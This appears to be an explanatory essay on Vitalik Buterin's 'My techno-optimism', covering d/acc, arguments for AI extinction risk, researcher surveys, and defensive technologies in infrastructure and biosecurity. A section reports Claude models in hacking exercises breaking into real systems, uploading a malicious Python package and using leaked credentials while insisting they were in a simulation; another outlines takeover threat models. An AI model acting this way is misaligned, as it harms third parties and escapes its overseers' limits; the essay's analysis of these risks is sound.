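# Vitalik Buterin's essay "My techno-optimism": its argument and structure

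## The essay's setting, its case for technology and the exception it makes for AI

*My techno-optimism* is an essay of about 10,000 words that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published on his personal website on 27 November 2023. Buterin argues that technology has done people enormous good, that artificial intelligence is a special case that calls for unusual care, and that society should speed up technologies that protect people without handing power to a few. He calls this program d/acc, where the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential.

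Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions and programs that thousands of computers keep synchronized without a central operator. Buterin proposed it in 2013, at 19, and wrote the essay at 29. In between, much of his work aimed to keep any single company or piece of software from dominating the network. In 2021 he also received an accidental windfall of a joke cryptocurrency, which paid for two organizations that fund medical research, mostly on Covid and other airborne diseases. He uses both experiences as evidence in the essay.

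### What Buterin was answering

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for using markets and capitalism to build it, and he attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. Responses from economists and columnists were mixed. Buterin describes his feelings about techno-optimism as "warm, but nuanced".

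The manifesto had a younger movement behind it, effective accelerationism (e/acc), one of whose leading figures wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its followers want technological progress, including AI, to go as fast as possible, because every year of delay postpones the benefits. Buterin agrees with them on many points. He thinks the American drug regulator (FDA) is far too slow to approve treatments, and that bioethicists treat twenty deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed cure as a statistic. He disagrees with the movement about AI and about its enthusiasm for weapons, which seems to him to require believing that the strongest military power will nearly always be in the right.

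Ten days before the essay came out, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to resign en masse, and Altman soon returned. Buterin saw the same debate in this dispute, much of which concerned the dangers of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks) and whether OpenAI was moving too fast. Later in the essay, he draws a lesson from the affair about small boards with large powers.

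The people Buterin thanks for feedback suggest whom he hoped to reach. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

### Three pictures and a plan

Near the top of the essay, Buterin presents three pictures side by side. The anti-technology view shows safety behind us and dystopia ahead. The accelerationist view shows dangers behind and utopia ahead. The last picture, labeled "My view", shows dangers behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. Buterin therefore rejects both the anti-technology idea that going back would be safe and the accelerationist assumption that there is only one way forward.

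Buterin begins the essay with the benefits of technology and with the environment, where progress did the most obvious harm. He then argues that AI differs from earlier inventions because it might kill everyone, leave people alive as something like pets, or let a small group rule without limit. The longest part comes next and presents d/acc, covering defensive technologies for infrastructure, health, computer security and public information, along with some tools for group decisions. After that, he asks what to do about superintelligence, and he prefers merging human minds with the machines. The essay closes with two short parts, one addressed to readers of various political persuasions and one praising humanity as "the brightest star".

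### The benefits of technology and the cost of delay

The essay's main evidence is a chart of life expectancy since 1900 for Africa and eight countries, including Japan, India, Russia and the United States. Life expectancy dips during the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, then keeps rising. Improvements in food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure outweighed those losses. Buterin also cites falling poverty, cheap goods, online maps and access to information, and he expects further gains. He thinks the result may exceed almost anyone's expectations if biotechnology advances over the next 75 years as computers did over the last 75.

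He infers from this that even a decade of delay does great harm. He considers slowing just one sector of an economy risky too, since the sectors depend on one another. He also distrusts the record of those who argue for slowing down. The "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, which held that growing population and industry would exhaust the Earth's resources, helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India.

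The chart is hard to dispute as evidence about technology in general over a century, and Buterin restricts his claim to "those axes where we can measure". The chart, however, is no evidence about a rare danger that would end the series, because every year before such an event would look like progress. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen responded two days after the essay in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023). He shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology down but warns against equating technological progress with human progress. Some of the largest gains came from social inventions such as voting and civil rights, and progress sometimes meant giving up a technology, as with asbestos.

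### Version N and version N+1

Buterin believes that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. He thinks the world puts too much effort into some kinds of technology and too little into others, and that the pursuit of profit will not correct this. Climate change is the major exception to his account of improvement. He cites a worst-case estimate in which the poorest countries lose up to a quarter of their GDP, and studies that suggest a hundred million excess deaths by the end of the century.

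Buterin is still hopeful, because people have cleaned up pollution before. London's air was even dirtier in the late nineteenth century than during the Great Smog of 1952, and pollution has fallen ever since. When he visited China in 2014, he breathed smog that researchers estimated was cutting life expectancy by more than five years. By 2020, the air there often seemed as clean as in many Western cities. The ozone layer is recovering, and solar power has become a serious source of energy. He concludes that "version N" of a civilization's technology often causes a problem and "version N+1" fixes it, but only when people deliberately work for the fix. He contrasts this deliberate effort with the "techno-capital machine", Andreessen's phrase for markets and innovation driving each other upward.

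Buterin passes over a difference between the examples. Solar panels got better because governments, companies and engineers spent decades and a lot of money on them. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to phase out the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying it, and Nielsen lists those chemicals among the technologies that humanity chose to give up. Deliberate effort has therefore included bans on profitable products. This is hard to reconcile with Buterin's reluctance to slow anything down, and d/acc relies much more on building things than on forbidding them. Nielsen also notices that Buterin never specifies how to change markets so that they push technology in better directions. A price on carbon is one known method, and safety in general is a public good that markets tend to undersupply.

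An early reader of the essay raised a more serious objection. Smog, acid rain and the ozone hole had all existed for years before anyone solved them, but with superintelligence there may be only one try. If version N is dangerous enough to wipe out humanity quickly, nobody will be around to build version N+1.

Another reader replied that this depends on how steeply an AI's real-world power grows with the computing power behind it. If the growth is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in computing adds only the same fixed amount of ability. People who still held most of the computers and weapons could then beat an escaped superintelligence with weaker systems that they controlled. They could not if the growth is much steeper. Nobody has settled this, and specialists are divided. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked machine learning researchers what would happen after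 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would follow within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. People would have time to react if the change took thirty years, but might not if it took two.

Buterin concedes much of the objection when he discusses AI, though he does not connect it with his moral. He writes that a hostile superintelligence "may well leave no survivors", and near the end he mentions traps from which humanity could not escape. Only part of the lesson of the smog therefore applies to AI. Deliberate effort is still necessary, but the fact that repairs have usually come in time is no longer reassuring.

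### A new kind of mind

Buterin observes that people who dismiss worries about AI tend to group it with the printing press, the telephone, the airplane, contraception and social media. Each of these upset the existing order and had its opponents, and on balance the pessimists were wrong every time. Buterin puts AI in a different class because he sees it as a new type of mind that is quickly gaining intelligence and has a serious chance of becoming "the new apex species on the planet". He compares it to humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single cells, the origin of life, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, when machines overtook people in physical strength.

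The choice of reference class matters a lot here because it excludes the pessimists' long record of being wrong from the evidence. The class also has only four members, and they support different conclusions. Single-celled organisms still vastly outnumber all others. Monkeys survive, though largely because humans allow it. After the Industrial Revolution, people remained in charge of machines far stronger than themselves. No ancestor species designed its successor, whereas engineers train AI systems and can, to some extent, choose what they train. The comparison gives good reason to set aside the usual base rate for new inventions, but it does not provide a replacement.

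Nielsen's chess example applies here, although he aims it at a later passage, on whether people could keep control of machines smarter than themselves. Chess computers play vastly better than any human in a very competitive game, but Nielsen remarks that they show no sign of taking over the world championship. Being better than people at a task does not by itself make a system their rival. The system would also need abilities broad enough to act in the world at large and an aim that leads it to act against people, which is what the argument about extinction is meant to establish.

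### The argument for extinction

Buterin gives the argument in two short paragraphs. Its steps are these:

1. Very different final goals give a superintelligent agent the same intermediate aims, above all to gain resources and to keep itself safe. The name for this thesis is instrumental convergence.
2. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are a predictable threat to such an agent's safety. Its intermediate aims therefore bring it into conflict with people.
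3. Developers could try to give the AI the goal of loving and protecting humans, but nobody knows how to do so in a way that holds up when the AI meets an unexpected situation.
4. A climate disaster, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would leave islands of civilization to rebuild from. A superintelligence could hunt down the survivors, and even Mars might not be safe.

The first step concerns what would be useful to an agent, but how far the agent goes to get it depends on its goal. A system whose only goal is to finish one modest task by Friday has little use for a planet's resources. The argument therefore needs AIs that have open-ended goals or that pursue limited ones without restraint, which Buterin doesn't say. He also doesn't explain how conflict would lead to humanity's defeat. Holden Karnofsky's version, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, does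 explain this by saying that AIs develop unintended aims, then deceive, manipulate and overpower people as needed.

Buterin calls all this speculative and says that everyone should be wary of stories with many steps. He still thinks the arguments are worth worrying about "at least a little bit" because they have survived more than a decade of scrutiny. Researchers in the field mostly agree that the arguments have some merit. AI Impacts showed survey respondents a version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which combines imperfectly specified goals with the drive for resources and survival. About 58% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and only 4% said it was not a real problem. But 40% considered it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, while 27% considered it more valuable.

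### What the surveys measured

To support the argument, Buterin writes that machine learning researchers in a 2022 survey on average put the chance that AI will "literally kill us all" at 5–10%, about the same as a person's chance of dying from injuries and other non-biological causes. The survey, by AI Impacts, drew 738 responses from authors at two leading conferences, a response rate of 17%. The table gives the wording of its questions, with the figures from a repeat in 2023.

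| Year | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 14% |
| 2022 | AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | not given |
| 2022 | Human inability to control AI causes the same | 10% | not given |
| 2023 | AI advances cause the same | 5% | 16.2% |

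None of the questions asked only about literal killing. Permanent disempowerment includes worlds in which everyone lives but nobody has a say, which Buterin treats as a separate worry. The mistake is easy to make because AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* refers only to "human extinction" and leaves the fuller wording to footnotes. Buterin's "on average" misleads in the opposite direction, since 5% and 10% are medians. The means are higher because opinions vary so widely. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, and 48% gave it at least a 10% chance.

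Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that such questions promote the very fear they ask about. The 2022 results do give reason to doubt the figure's precision. The median probability of a catastrophe from loss of control was twice the median for an AI catastrophe of any kind, even though the first is only one form of the second and can't be more likely. Different random subsets of people answered the two questions, so individuals were not necessarily inconsistent, but the comparison with injuries still suggests more precision than the figure has. Actuaries calculate the risk of fatal injury from death records, while the AI figure is a summary of guesses.

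The surveys, including later rounds, show that the worry is common among specialists. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The mean in the table's last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Grace and colleagues surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, most were academics with no company affiliation, over half gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority, up from 69% in 2022. Buterin's own estimate appears to be close to this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), whose list draws on secondary sources, puts it at 10%.

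### A test of the premise about goals

The third step of the argument, that no known method gives an AI goals that persist in an unexpected situation, was hard to test in 2023. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes something close to a test of this claim. Several Claude models were working on hacking exercises, each of which involved finding a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet, and in four incidents they broke into real systems.

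The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. To get an email account, it first tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then found a free disposable address. It used the address to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it kept stating that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, its behavior hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

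This supports Buterin's third step fairly directly. Anthropic had trained its models to avoid such harm, but the training failed in circumstances its tests had never covered: mixed signals about what was real, and an exercise with no solution within the permitted bounds. The support for instrumental convergence is weaker. Mythos 5 did gather accounts and credentials as means to an end, as the thesis predicts, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to evade oversight and no coordination between agents. Nothing in the four incidents resembles an AI protecting itself from people.

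The state of knowledge is now somewhat better than "no idea", Buterin's phrase in 2023. In a simulated replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30%. Anthropic tentatively credits better training, though it could not find a single root cause. Version N+1 is an improvement on version N, though still an incomplete one, and the engineers were able to look for it because version N had done little damage.

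## Centralized control and the case for defensive technology

AI could also do lasting harm while obeying its owners perfectly, if the owners are the wrong people. Buterin introduces this fear with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". A despot with a large empire has to delegate to local officials, who weaken his orders, and he can't pay attention to every village, so people keep some practical freedom where he isn't looking. Buterin admits that local bullies also benefit from the despot's absence, but distance and inattention limit the harm a bad ruler can do.

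Modern transport made distance less of a limit on centralized control in the twentieth century, and Buterin thinks the totalitarian empires of the 1940s were partly a result. He expects AI to remove another limit, human attention, because machines can read everything that surveillance collects. Some authoritarian governments already let protests go ahead, then identify the participants and quietly pursue them. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that the same managerial technology would let an elite of 500, "or even a 5-person board", keep tight control over a whole country.

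Rulers have also depended on people who could refuse to obey. Buterin credits such people with preventing nuclear wars, letting the Berlin Wall open and saving lives during the Holocaust. He quotes a pseudonymous writer, 0xAlpha, who says that even Hitler had to spend years persuading Germans to fight. Robot soldiers do not need to be persuaded, so a dictator could get drunk at ten in the evening, lose his temper on Twitter at eleven and have an invasion fleet across the border by midnight. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but had not agreed on a binding treaty by November 2026.

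The last step in Buterin's argument is lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can undo. Opponents of earlier regimes could hide somewhere remote and regroup, whereas a regime with AI might watch enough of the world to leave them nowhere to hide. But lock-in requires more than good surveillance, because dictatorships also fall when the people at the top turn on one another or a rival state defeats them, and watching the public does little to prevent either. AI seems much more likely to make repression easier than to make it permanent.

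Nielsen is puzzled that Apple, which knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, doesn't behave like the Stasi. The usual explanations, that Apple has no police force and that its customers can leave, only partly convince him. Something other than a lack of information restrains such companies, and Buterin's argument depends on whether AI would remove that restraint too.

### The lesson of the OpenAI board

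OpenAI had to make a profit for its investors but also wanted a check on moves that might endanger the world, so it gave its board the power to fire the chief executive. Buterin considers this well-intentioned but calls the result, after the attempt to remove Sam Altman, "an abject failure". Five unaccountable people made the decision on secret information and refused to explain it until employees threatened to quit. The staff in effect became an improvised union on the side of a billionaire. Buterin sees the same flaw in many plans to save the world, which give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it well.

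The affair is weaker evidence about the power of boards than about the effect of obedient AI systems. The board had formal authority and still lost, because OpenAI could not run without employees who were free to leave. A company whose work was done by AI systems would have no staff to walk out, so whoever held formal authority would probably win.

### What d/acc means

Buterin uses the name d/acc for a way to deal with dangers that doesn't rely on such groups. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. Defense means technology that makes it easier to protect people than to attack them. He uses "attack" broadly, for anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to. Decentralization means that the protection should work without a large central actor in charge. Democracy covers tools that help a group find agreement and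 decide for itself, which he admits are only loosely defensive. Differential means speeding up some technologies more than others.

The aims that the "d" in Buterin's "d/acc" stands for, such as defense and decentralization, can conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at a small cost. This is clearly defense, but whoever does the monitoring could abuse the position. Buterin gives no rule for which aim should take priority.

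The "differential" part of d/acc is older than the essay. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, use the term "differential technology development" for advancing technologies that reduce risk ahead of those that increase it. Buterin recommends a 2022 explanation of the idea by University of Oxford researchers. Someone could follow this principle by giving one trusted agency control of every dangerous machine, but under d/acc that would be a serious failure, because it also matters who controls the technology.

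Buterin calls d/acc a subspecies of e/acc, "just one that is much more selective and intentional", but the two differ more than this suggests. Followers of e/acc rely on competition to sort good technologies from bad, while Buterin wants builders to do some of the sorting beforehand.

### Mountains, steppes and an unpopular vote

Buterin argues that besides reducing deaths and destruction, defense has a political benefit, because free government does better where attacking is hard. His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions and many people don't know who the president is. Clever politics helped it survive among stronger neighbors, but so did its mountains. The Southeast Asian highlands that scholars call Zomia sheltered societies with hardly any state. He sees the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppes, where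 armies could ride anywhere. Water can also protect a country, and he thinks island states share Switzerland's best feature, which is that voluntary trade is easy and invasion is difficult.

These are a few chosen cases, and medieval castles are an obvious counterexample. Castles were excellent defensive technology, but they protected lords from their own peasants as well as from each other. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, the Chinese translation of a follow-up to the essay, Buterin (2025) says the defense he means resembles Switzerland or Zomia rather than feudal lords and their castles. This clarification is fair, but it gives up part of the original claim, because defense that helps freedom when ordinary people have it can entrench rulers when only they have it.

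His other evidence comes from Gitcoin Grants, a program that funds projects around Ethereum. It uses quadratic funding, in which the number of a project's supporters counts for more than the size of their contributions. In the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would receive $10,000 if a hundred people gave $1 each, but only $100 if one person gave $100. Real programs scale these amounts down to fit their budgets. In the fourth round, some of the highest-earning recipients were Twitter influencers, whom part of the community considered harmful. People could signal that a project was a public good, but not that it was a public bad. Buterin notes that a fully neutral system of this kind would fund both sides of a war.

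For the fifth round, Buterin proposed negative contributions, which would let anyone pay $1 to reduce a project's funding and in effect send the money to the other projects. Many people hated the idea. He concludes that communities without a central authority are bad at responding to harm, which is why mob justice is the standard example of decentralized rule going wrong, and why even very democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a board. In his view, the best response is often to tolerate what offends us. Where that is unrealistic, he would rather make the harm difficult to inflict. People with secure computers, for instance, have less need to hunt down every hacker.

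Nielsen agrees about human nature and notes that the public tends to dislike short sellers, who profit when a company's shares fall. But one funding round in one small community shows that people disliked a mechanism, not that it made worse decisions, and courts routinely punish harms without turning into mobs. The case supports preferring prevention where it is possible, and Buterin claims little more than that, since he accepts that defensive technology won't work in every domain.

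### Tools that serve both sides

A program that favors defensive technology needs to recognize it, which is hard because many tools help both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which can be used to repair systems or break into them. Nielsen observes that countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive. Judging a technology by its effects doesn't help much either, because a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine, and nobody would call the vaccine a weapon.

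The mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that the problem had no solution. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the ...", and that attempts to keep military science apart from the rest succeed for perhaps five years. The economist Clancy (2024) quotes this passage in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, but argues that if AI may soon transform society, a few years' head start for the safer technologies could be worth a lot.

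Buterin replies by comparing defense with freedom. People disagree about whether high taxes reduce freedom or increase it by protecting the poor, but hardly anyone abandons the concept of freedom. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it matters little which side is ahead now, because the aim in either case is to push the balance further toward defense.

That works for tools that clearly favor one side, such as better ventilation, which favors defense. Whether a program that finds security flaws helps attackers or defenders depends on who gets it first and how quickly they act. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that critical infrastructure often runs software that nobody has patched for years, sometimes decades. The same program could therefore protect a company that fixes flaws quickly but endanger a waterworks. Builders who follow d/acc have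 to consider who gets a tool first as well as what they are building.

### Whether AI favors attack

A more serious worry is that AI itself may favor attack over defense. One early commenter, drawing on posts by the computer engineer Wei Dai, argued that training an AI to manipulate people is a straightforward optimization problem, but training one to protect them from manipulation is much harder. AI may also favor concentration. Large firms lose much of their advantage to the difficulty of getting many people to work together. Copies of one AI could avoid most of that difficulty and so profitably take over much larger parts of the economy. The commenter also expected AI to help science more than moral and political thought, because science has clear right answers to train on.

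*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that attackers have the advantage in biology and infrastructure. Developing a cure takes far longer than releasing a virus, and an intruder needs only one flaw that the defender overlooked. Spending more on defense doesn't always overcome this advantage. The United States spent heavily on a shield against nuclear missiles during the Cold War and never got one that worked.

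Barnett and Scher argue that if powerful AI spreads to everyone, including terrorists, defense has to succeed in every domain where someone could cause a catastrophe, which they call "a very strong requirement". Threats of retaliation can't make up for gaps in defense because they don't deter suicide attackers. Strong controls on the supply chains of dangerous technologies would help, but they would require far more government involvement than a program of voluntary building would.

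In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Buterin answered that one domain favoring attack does not mean failure, because domains that favor defense can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, yet it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago. A skeptical reader replied that nuclear weapons make warfare hugely favor attack, and that secure computers don't stop a biological virus.

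Both can be right about different attacks. Someone who has to steal a design, order materials without raising suspicion and then infect people in well-ventilated buildings faces several obstacles, and strength at one can make up for weakness at another. If one weapon is enough and nothing stands in its way, strength elsewhere can't compensate. Nielsen calls the extreme case "recipes for ruin", meaning technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make, but that we are too ignorant to make today. If they exist, he thinks d/acc is a good start, but the only sensible protection is not to discover them. Barnett and Scher concede that defensive technology may avoid some risks, but argue against relying on it alone.

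### Speed or direction

Clancy wrote his report about spending on science and the danger of engineered viruses, but a simple model in its appendix also helps to weigh e/acc against d/acc. Each year science increases the stock of technological capabilities by a rate *g*. A share *s* of them is useful for defense and a share *o* for offense. Large organizations such as governments can afford new capabilities at once, and everybody else waits *T* years until they are cheap. Only small groups attack, because few people want to cause mass death and it is hard to recruit many of them. Defenders therefore draw on today's stock and attackers on the stock of *T* years ago, which was smaller by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*T*. The ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

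$$\frac{s}{o}(1+g)^T$$

Suppose science produces equal shares of both, grows by 3% a year and takes 20 years to reach small groups. The ratio is then 1.03 to the power of 20, or 1.81. Faster growth raises the ratio whatever the shares are, so in this model faster science improves the balance even if most of its results are dangerous.

AI changes this if it gives small groups a fraction *x* of the newer capabilities that they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio becomes

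$$\frac{s}{o}\cdot\frac{1}{\frac{1-x}{(1+g)^T}+x}$$

If attackers have half of the newer capabilities, the ratio falls to about 1.29. If they have all of them, the ratio is 1 regardless of the growth rate. The table compares raising growth from 3% to 4% with keeping it at 3% and producing six defensive capabilities for every five offensive ones.

| Newer capabilities that AI gives attackers | Starting point | Faster science | Redirected science |
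|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | 2.19 | 2.17 |
| Half | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Speeding up science and redirecting it work about equally well as long as attackers have to wait. The more AI shortens the wait, the less speeding up achieves, while redirecting adds a fifth in every row. This supports Buterin against e/acc, but defenders have a head start in the model only because large organizations get everything first, which is the kind of concentration he distrusts. If d/acc succeeds in spreading tools to everyone at once, the head start disappears, and safety depends entirely on having chosen the right tools.

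The model simplifies by counting every capability equally, so a virus counts as much as a face mask. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a lead may be worth little in some fields, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model designed. Where progress nears a ceiling, there may be no lead at all. The model also assumes that states never attack. A government that turned on its own people or its neighbors, like Buterin's emperor, would have all current capabilities, and its victims would have no head start.

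Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the name Beff Jezos, doesn't think anyone needs to choose. He and Buterin debated in March 2026 on a16z crypto's podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), mainly about whether people can steer acceleration at all. The show's summary of e/acc is that "progress is the only path forward". According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a secondhand account of the debate, Verdon argues that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than rules can concentrate it, and that people who slow down to build safeguards may let less scrupulous rivals pull ahead. The account also describes an e/acc criticism that Buterin's blockchain tools don't change the fact that a few companies make the chips and own the giant data centers that advanced AI needs.

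The point about chips is good, but it also counts against Verdon, because the fast competition he recommends produced those few companies. And if he is right that progress spreads power quickly, attackers will soon get new capabilities, which is the case where speed helps least in Clancy's model.

### Who pays for defense

Even a builder who accepts all this may have no reason to act on it. Nielsen describes d/acc as largely an appeal to values, aimed at a public goods problem. The companies that made the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. A reader who replied to Buterin in 2025 raised the same problem over a longer period. The reader argued that if d/acc works because its followers admire the right inventions, it has to outlast them, and people usually drop a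 principle once it goes against their interests. For that reason, the reader would rather leave later generations good incentives than good advice.

Buterin's partial answer is to tell developers to build things that are profitable as well as protective, which he expects to attract more of them than telling them to stop. He also accepts government intervention where cultural pressure fails. Some investors have taken up the idea. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found startups, has a program that offers founders of defensive technology companies a stipend in return for an option to invest $250,000, according to an announcement in the 80,000 Hours interview. This approach helps defenses that customers will pay for, but does little for those that mostly benefit people other than the buyer, such as early warning of a pandemic. These need funding from governments or donors like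 Buterin.

### Seven philosophies

Near the end of the essay, Buterin claims that d/acc is compatible with seven outlooks: e/acc, libertarianism, the Plurality movement for better democratic technology, public health, blockchain advocacy, and the solarpunk and lunarpunk visions of the future, which emphasize ecology and privacy respectively. An idea that suits all of these might not guide the followers of any of them. One reader asked how people could unite behind 10,000 words of somebody's assorted beliefs and invited others to sum up d/acc in a paragraph.

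In the 2025 follow-up, Buterin argues for accelerating technology while favoring technologies that improve our ability to defend over those that improve our ability to do harm, and technologies that spread power over those that let an elite decide right and wrong for everyone. This principle counts against a government's secret surveillance system, even a very effective one, and against a cheap weapon that anybody can build. It also requires his libertarian readers to accept some regulation and his e/acc readers to give up some of their enthusiasm for weapons.

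The summary is less useful to someone who wants to know what to stop. Another commenter pointed out that d/acc can't unite people who think speeding up good technologies won't prevent disaster unless the world also slows or pauses some others.

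## The four kinds of defense: physical, biological, cyber and information

Buterin sorts the defensive technologies he wants people to build into four groups. He divides technology for the physical world by size into large-scale defense, which covers infrastructure and weapons, and microscopic defense, which for now means protection against disease. He divides digital technology by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense protects against acts where the wrongdoer is clear, such as breaking into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Info defense covers cases where outsiders may not agree on the culprit, such as when two political camps accuse each other of lying.

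Whether people agree on what counts as an attack affects who has to be in charge. A lock works without anyone judging the burglar, but a filter against lies requires someone to decide what counts as a lie. Buterin wants to avoid giving that job to a central authority.

### Supplies before weapons

Buterin thinks that, among large-scale defenses, sturdy infrastructure is more underrated than missile shields. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains, not from blast and radiation. He therefore wants tools that let people live comfortably without long supply chains, and he sees little risk that anyone will turn them into weapons. The extreme case would be a self-sufficient settlement on another planet, and the techniques it requires could help on Earth even if nobody ever builds one.

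Buterin's main example is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, which connects small dishes on the ground to the internet without local cables or masts. It kept much of Ukraine online after the Russian invasion. In the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked for a "Starlink of electricity", meaning independent solar power for every home and village, and for equivalents in food and vaccines.

Starlink fits poorly in a decentralized program. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, has said he refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to turn on coverage near Sevastopol for an attack on the Russian fleet. On 24 July 2025, a software failure shut down the network worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander reported lost connections along the entire front. Starlink protects its users against the destruction of local equipment but exposes them all to one company's mistakes and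 decisions. A village with its own solar panels and batteries is much closer to what Buterin wants. The Ukrainian case also weakens his claim about weapons, because the army uses the same dishes to direct drones.

Buterin is wary of working on weapons directly. He told 80,000 Hours that an engineer who joins the arms industry because of Ukraine may see a very different war a year later, and he mentioned Gaza. He also said that Ukraine, with hardly any navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which sounds like an ideal case of defense. His caution has a drawback. Resilient supplies keep people alive under attack but don't drive the attacker away, so Ukraine needed the sea drones as well as the satellite dishes.

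### Clean air and fast vaccines

Buterin expects more pandemics because cities are growing, people fly more and bioengineering makes dangerous pathogens easier to create. An engineered virus may also be impossible to trace to its maker. He models his response on the nineteenth-century campaign against cholera, in which engineers cleaned the water supply and so protected everyone, whatever their individual habits. He wants to do the same for air, and he also wants early detection, cheap tests and open-source vaccines that local factories can make and people can take as a nasal spray. Vaccines should be available worldwide within a month of the start of an outbreak. If this worked, governments would not need lockdowns or mandates.

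In the interview Buterin imagined a virus that kills 45% of those it infects and that each patient passes on to 18 others. To stop the outbreak from growing, people would have to prevent more than 17 of every 18 infections, or about 94%. No single measure is likely to do that, but the effects of several measures multiply. If ventilation, masks, tests and early isolation each halved transmission, each patient would infect 18 × (1/2)⁴ people, or just over one. A fifth measure that halved it again would end the outbreak. Sewage testing and social media posts could reveal the virus early, and Buterin argues that no government could hide an outbreak if hobbyists everywhere had open tools for this. He estimated that the neglected measures would cost at most $5 billion of public money.

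Balvi, one of the two organizations his cryptocurrency windfall paid for, funds work on most of these steps and insists that the results be open source. Its grants have gone to the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax, to EPIWATCH, which searches public data for signs of epidemics, and to masks, research on Long Covid and very cheap molecular tests.

The evidence on clean air is modest so far. In a randomized trial in JAMA Internal Medicine, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The rate of respiratory infections was about 9% lower with the lamps on, a difference that could easily be chance, although a second analysis of weekly cases found a clearer drop of about 12%. The lamps did not cover bedrooms, where residents also meet their carers, so wider coverage might achieve more, but both reductions are far short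 of a halving. Vaccines have also suffered a political setback. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, though mRNA is one of the fastest ways to make a vaccine against a new virus.

AI has made the biological threat more serious. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that software that screens synthetic DNA orders often missed them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix that caught most but not all of the redesigned versions. Defenders could distribute the fix quickly because it was software, but vaccines still have to go through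 trials and manufacturing. Buterin's one-month target depends on speeding up those steps, where AI helps less than with design.

### Secure devices and private proofs

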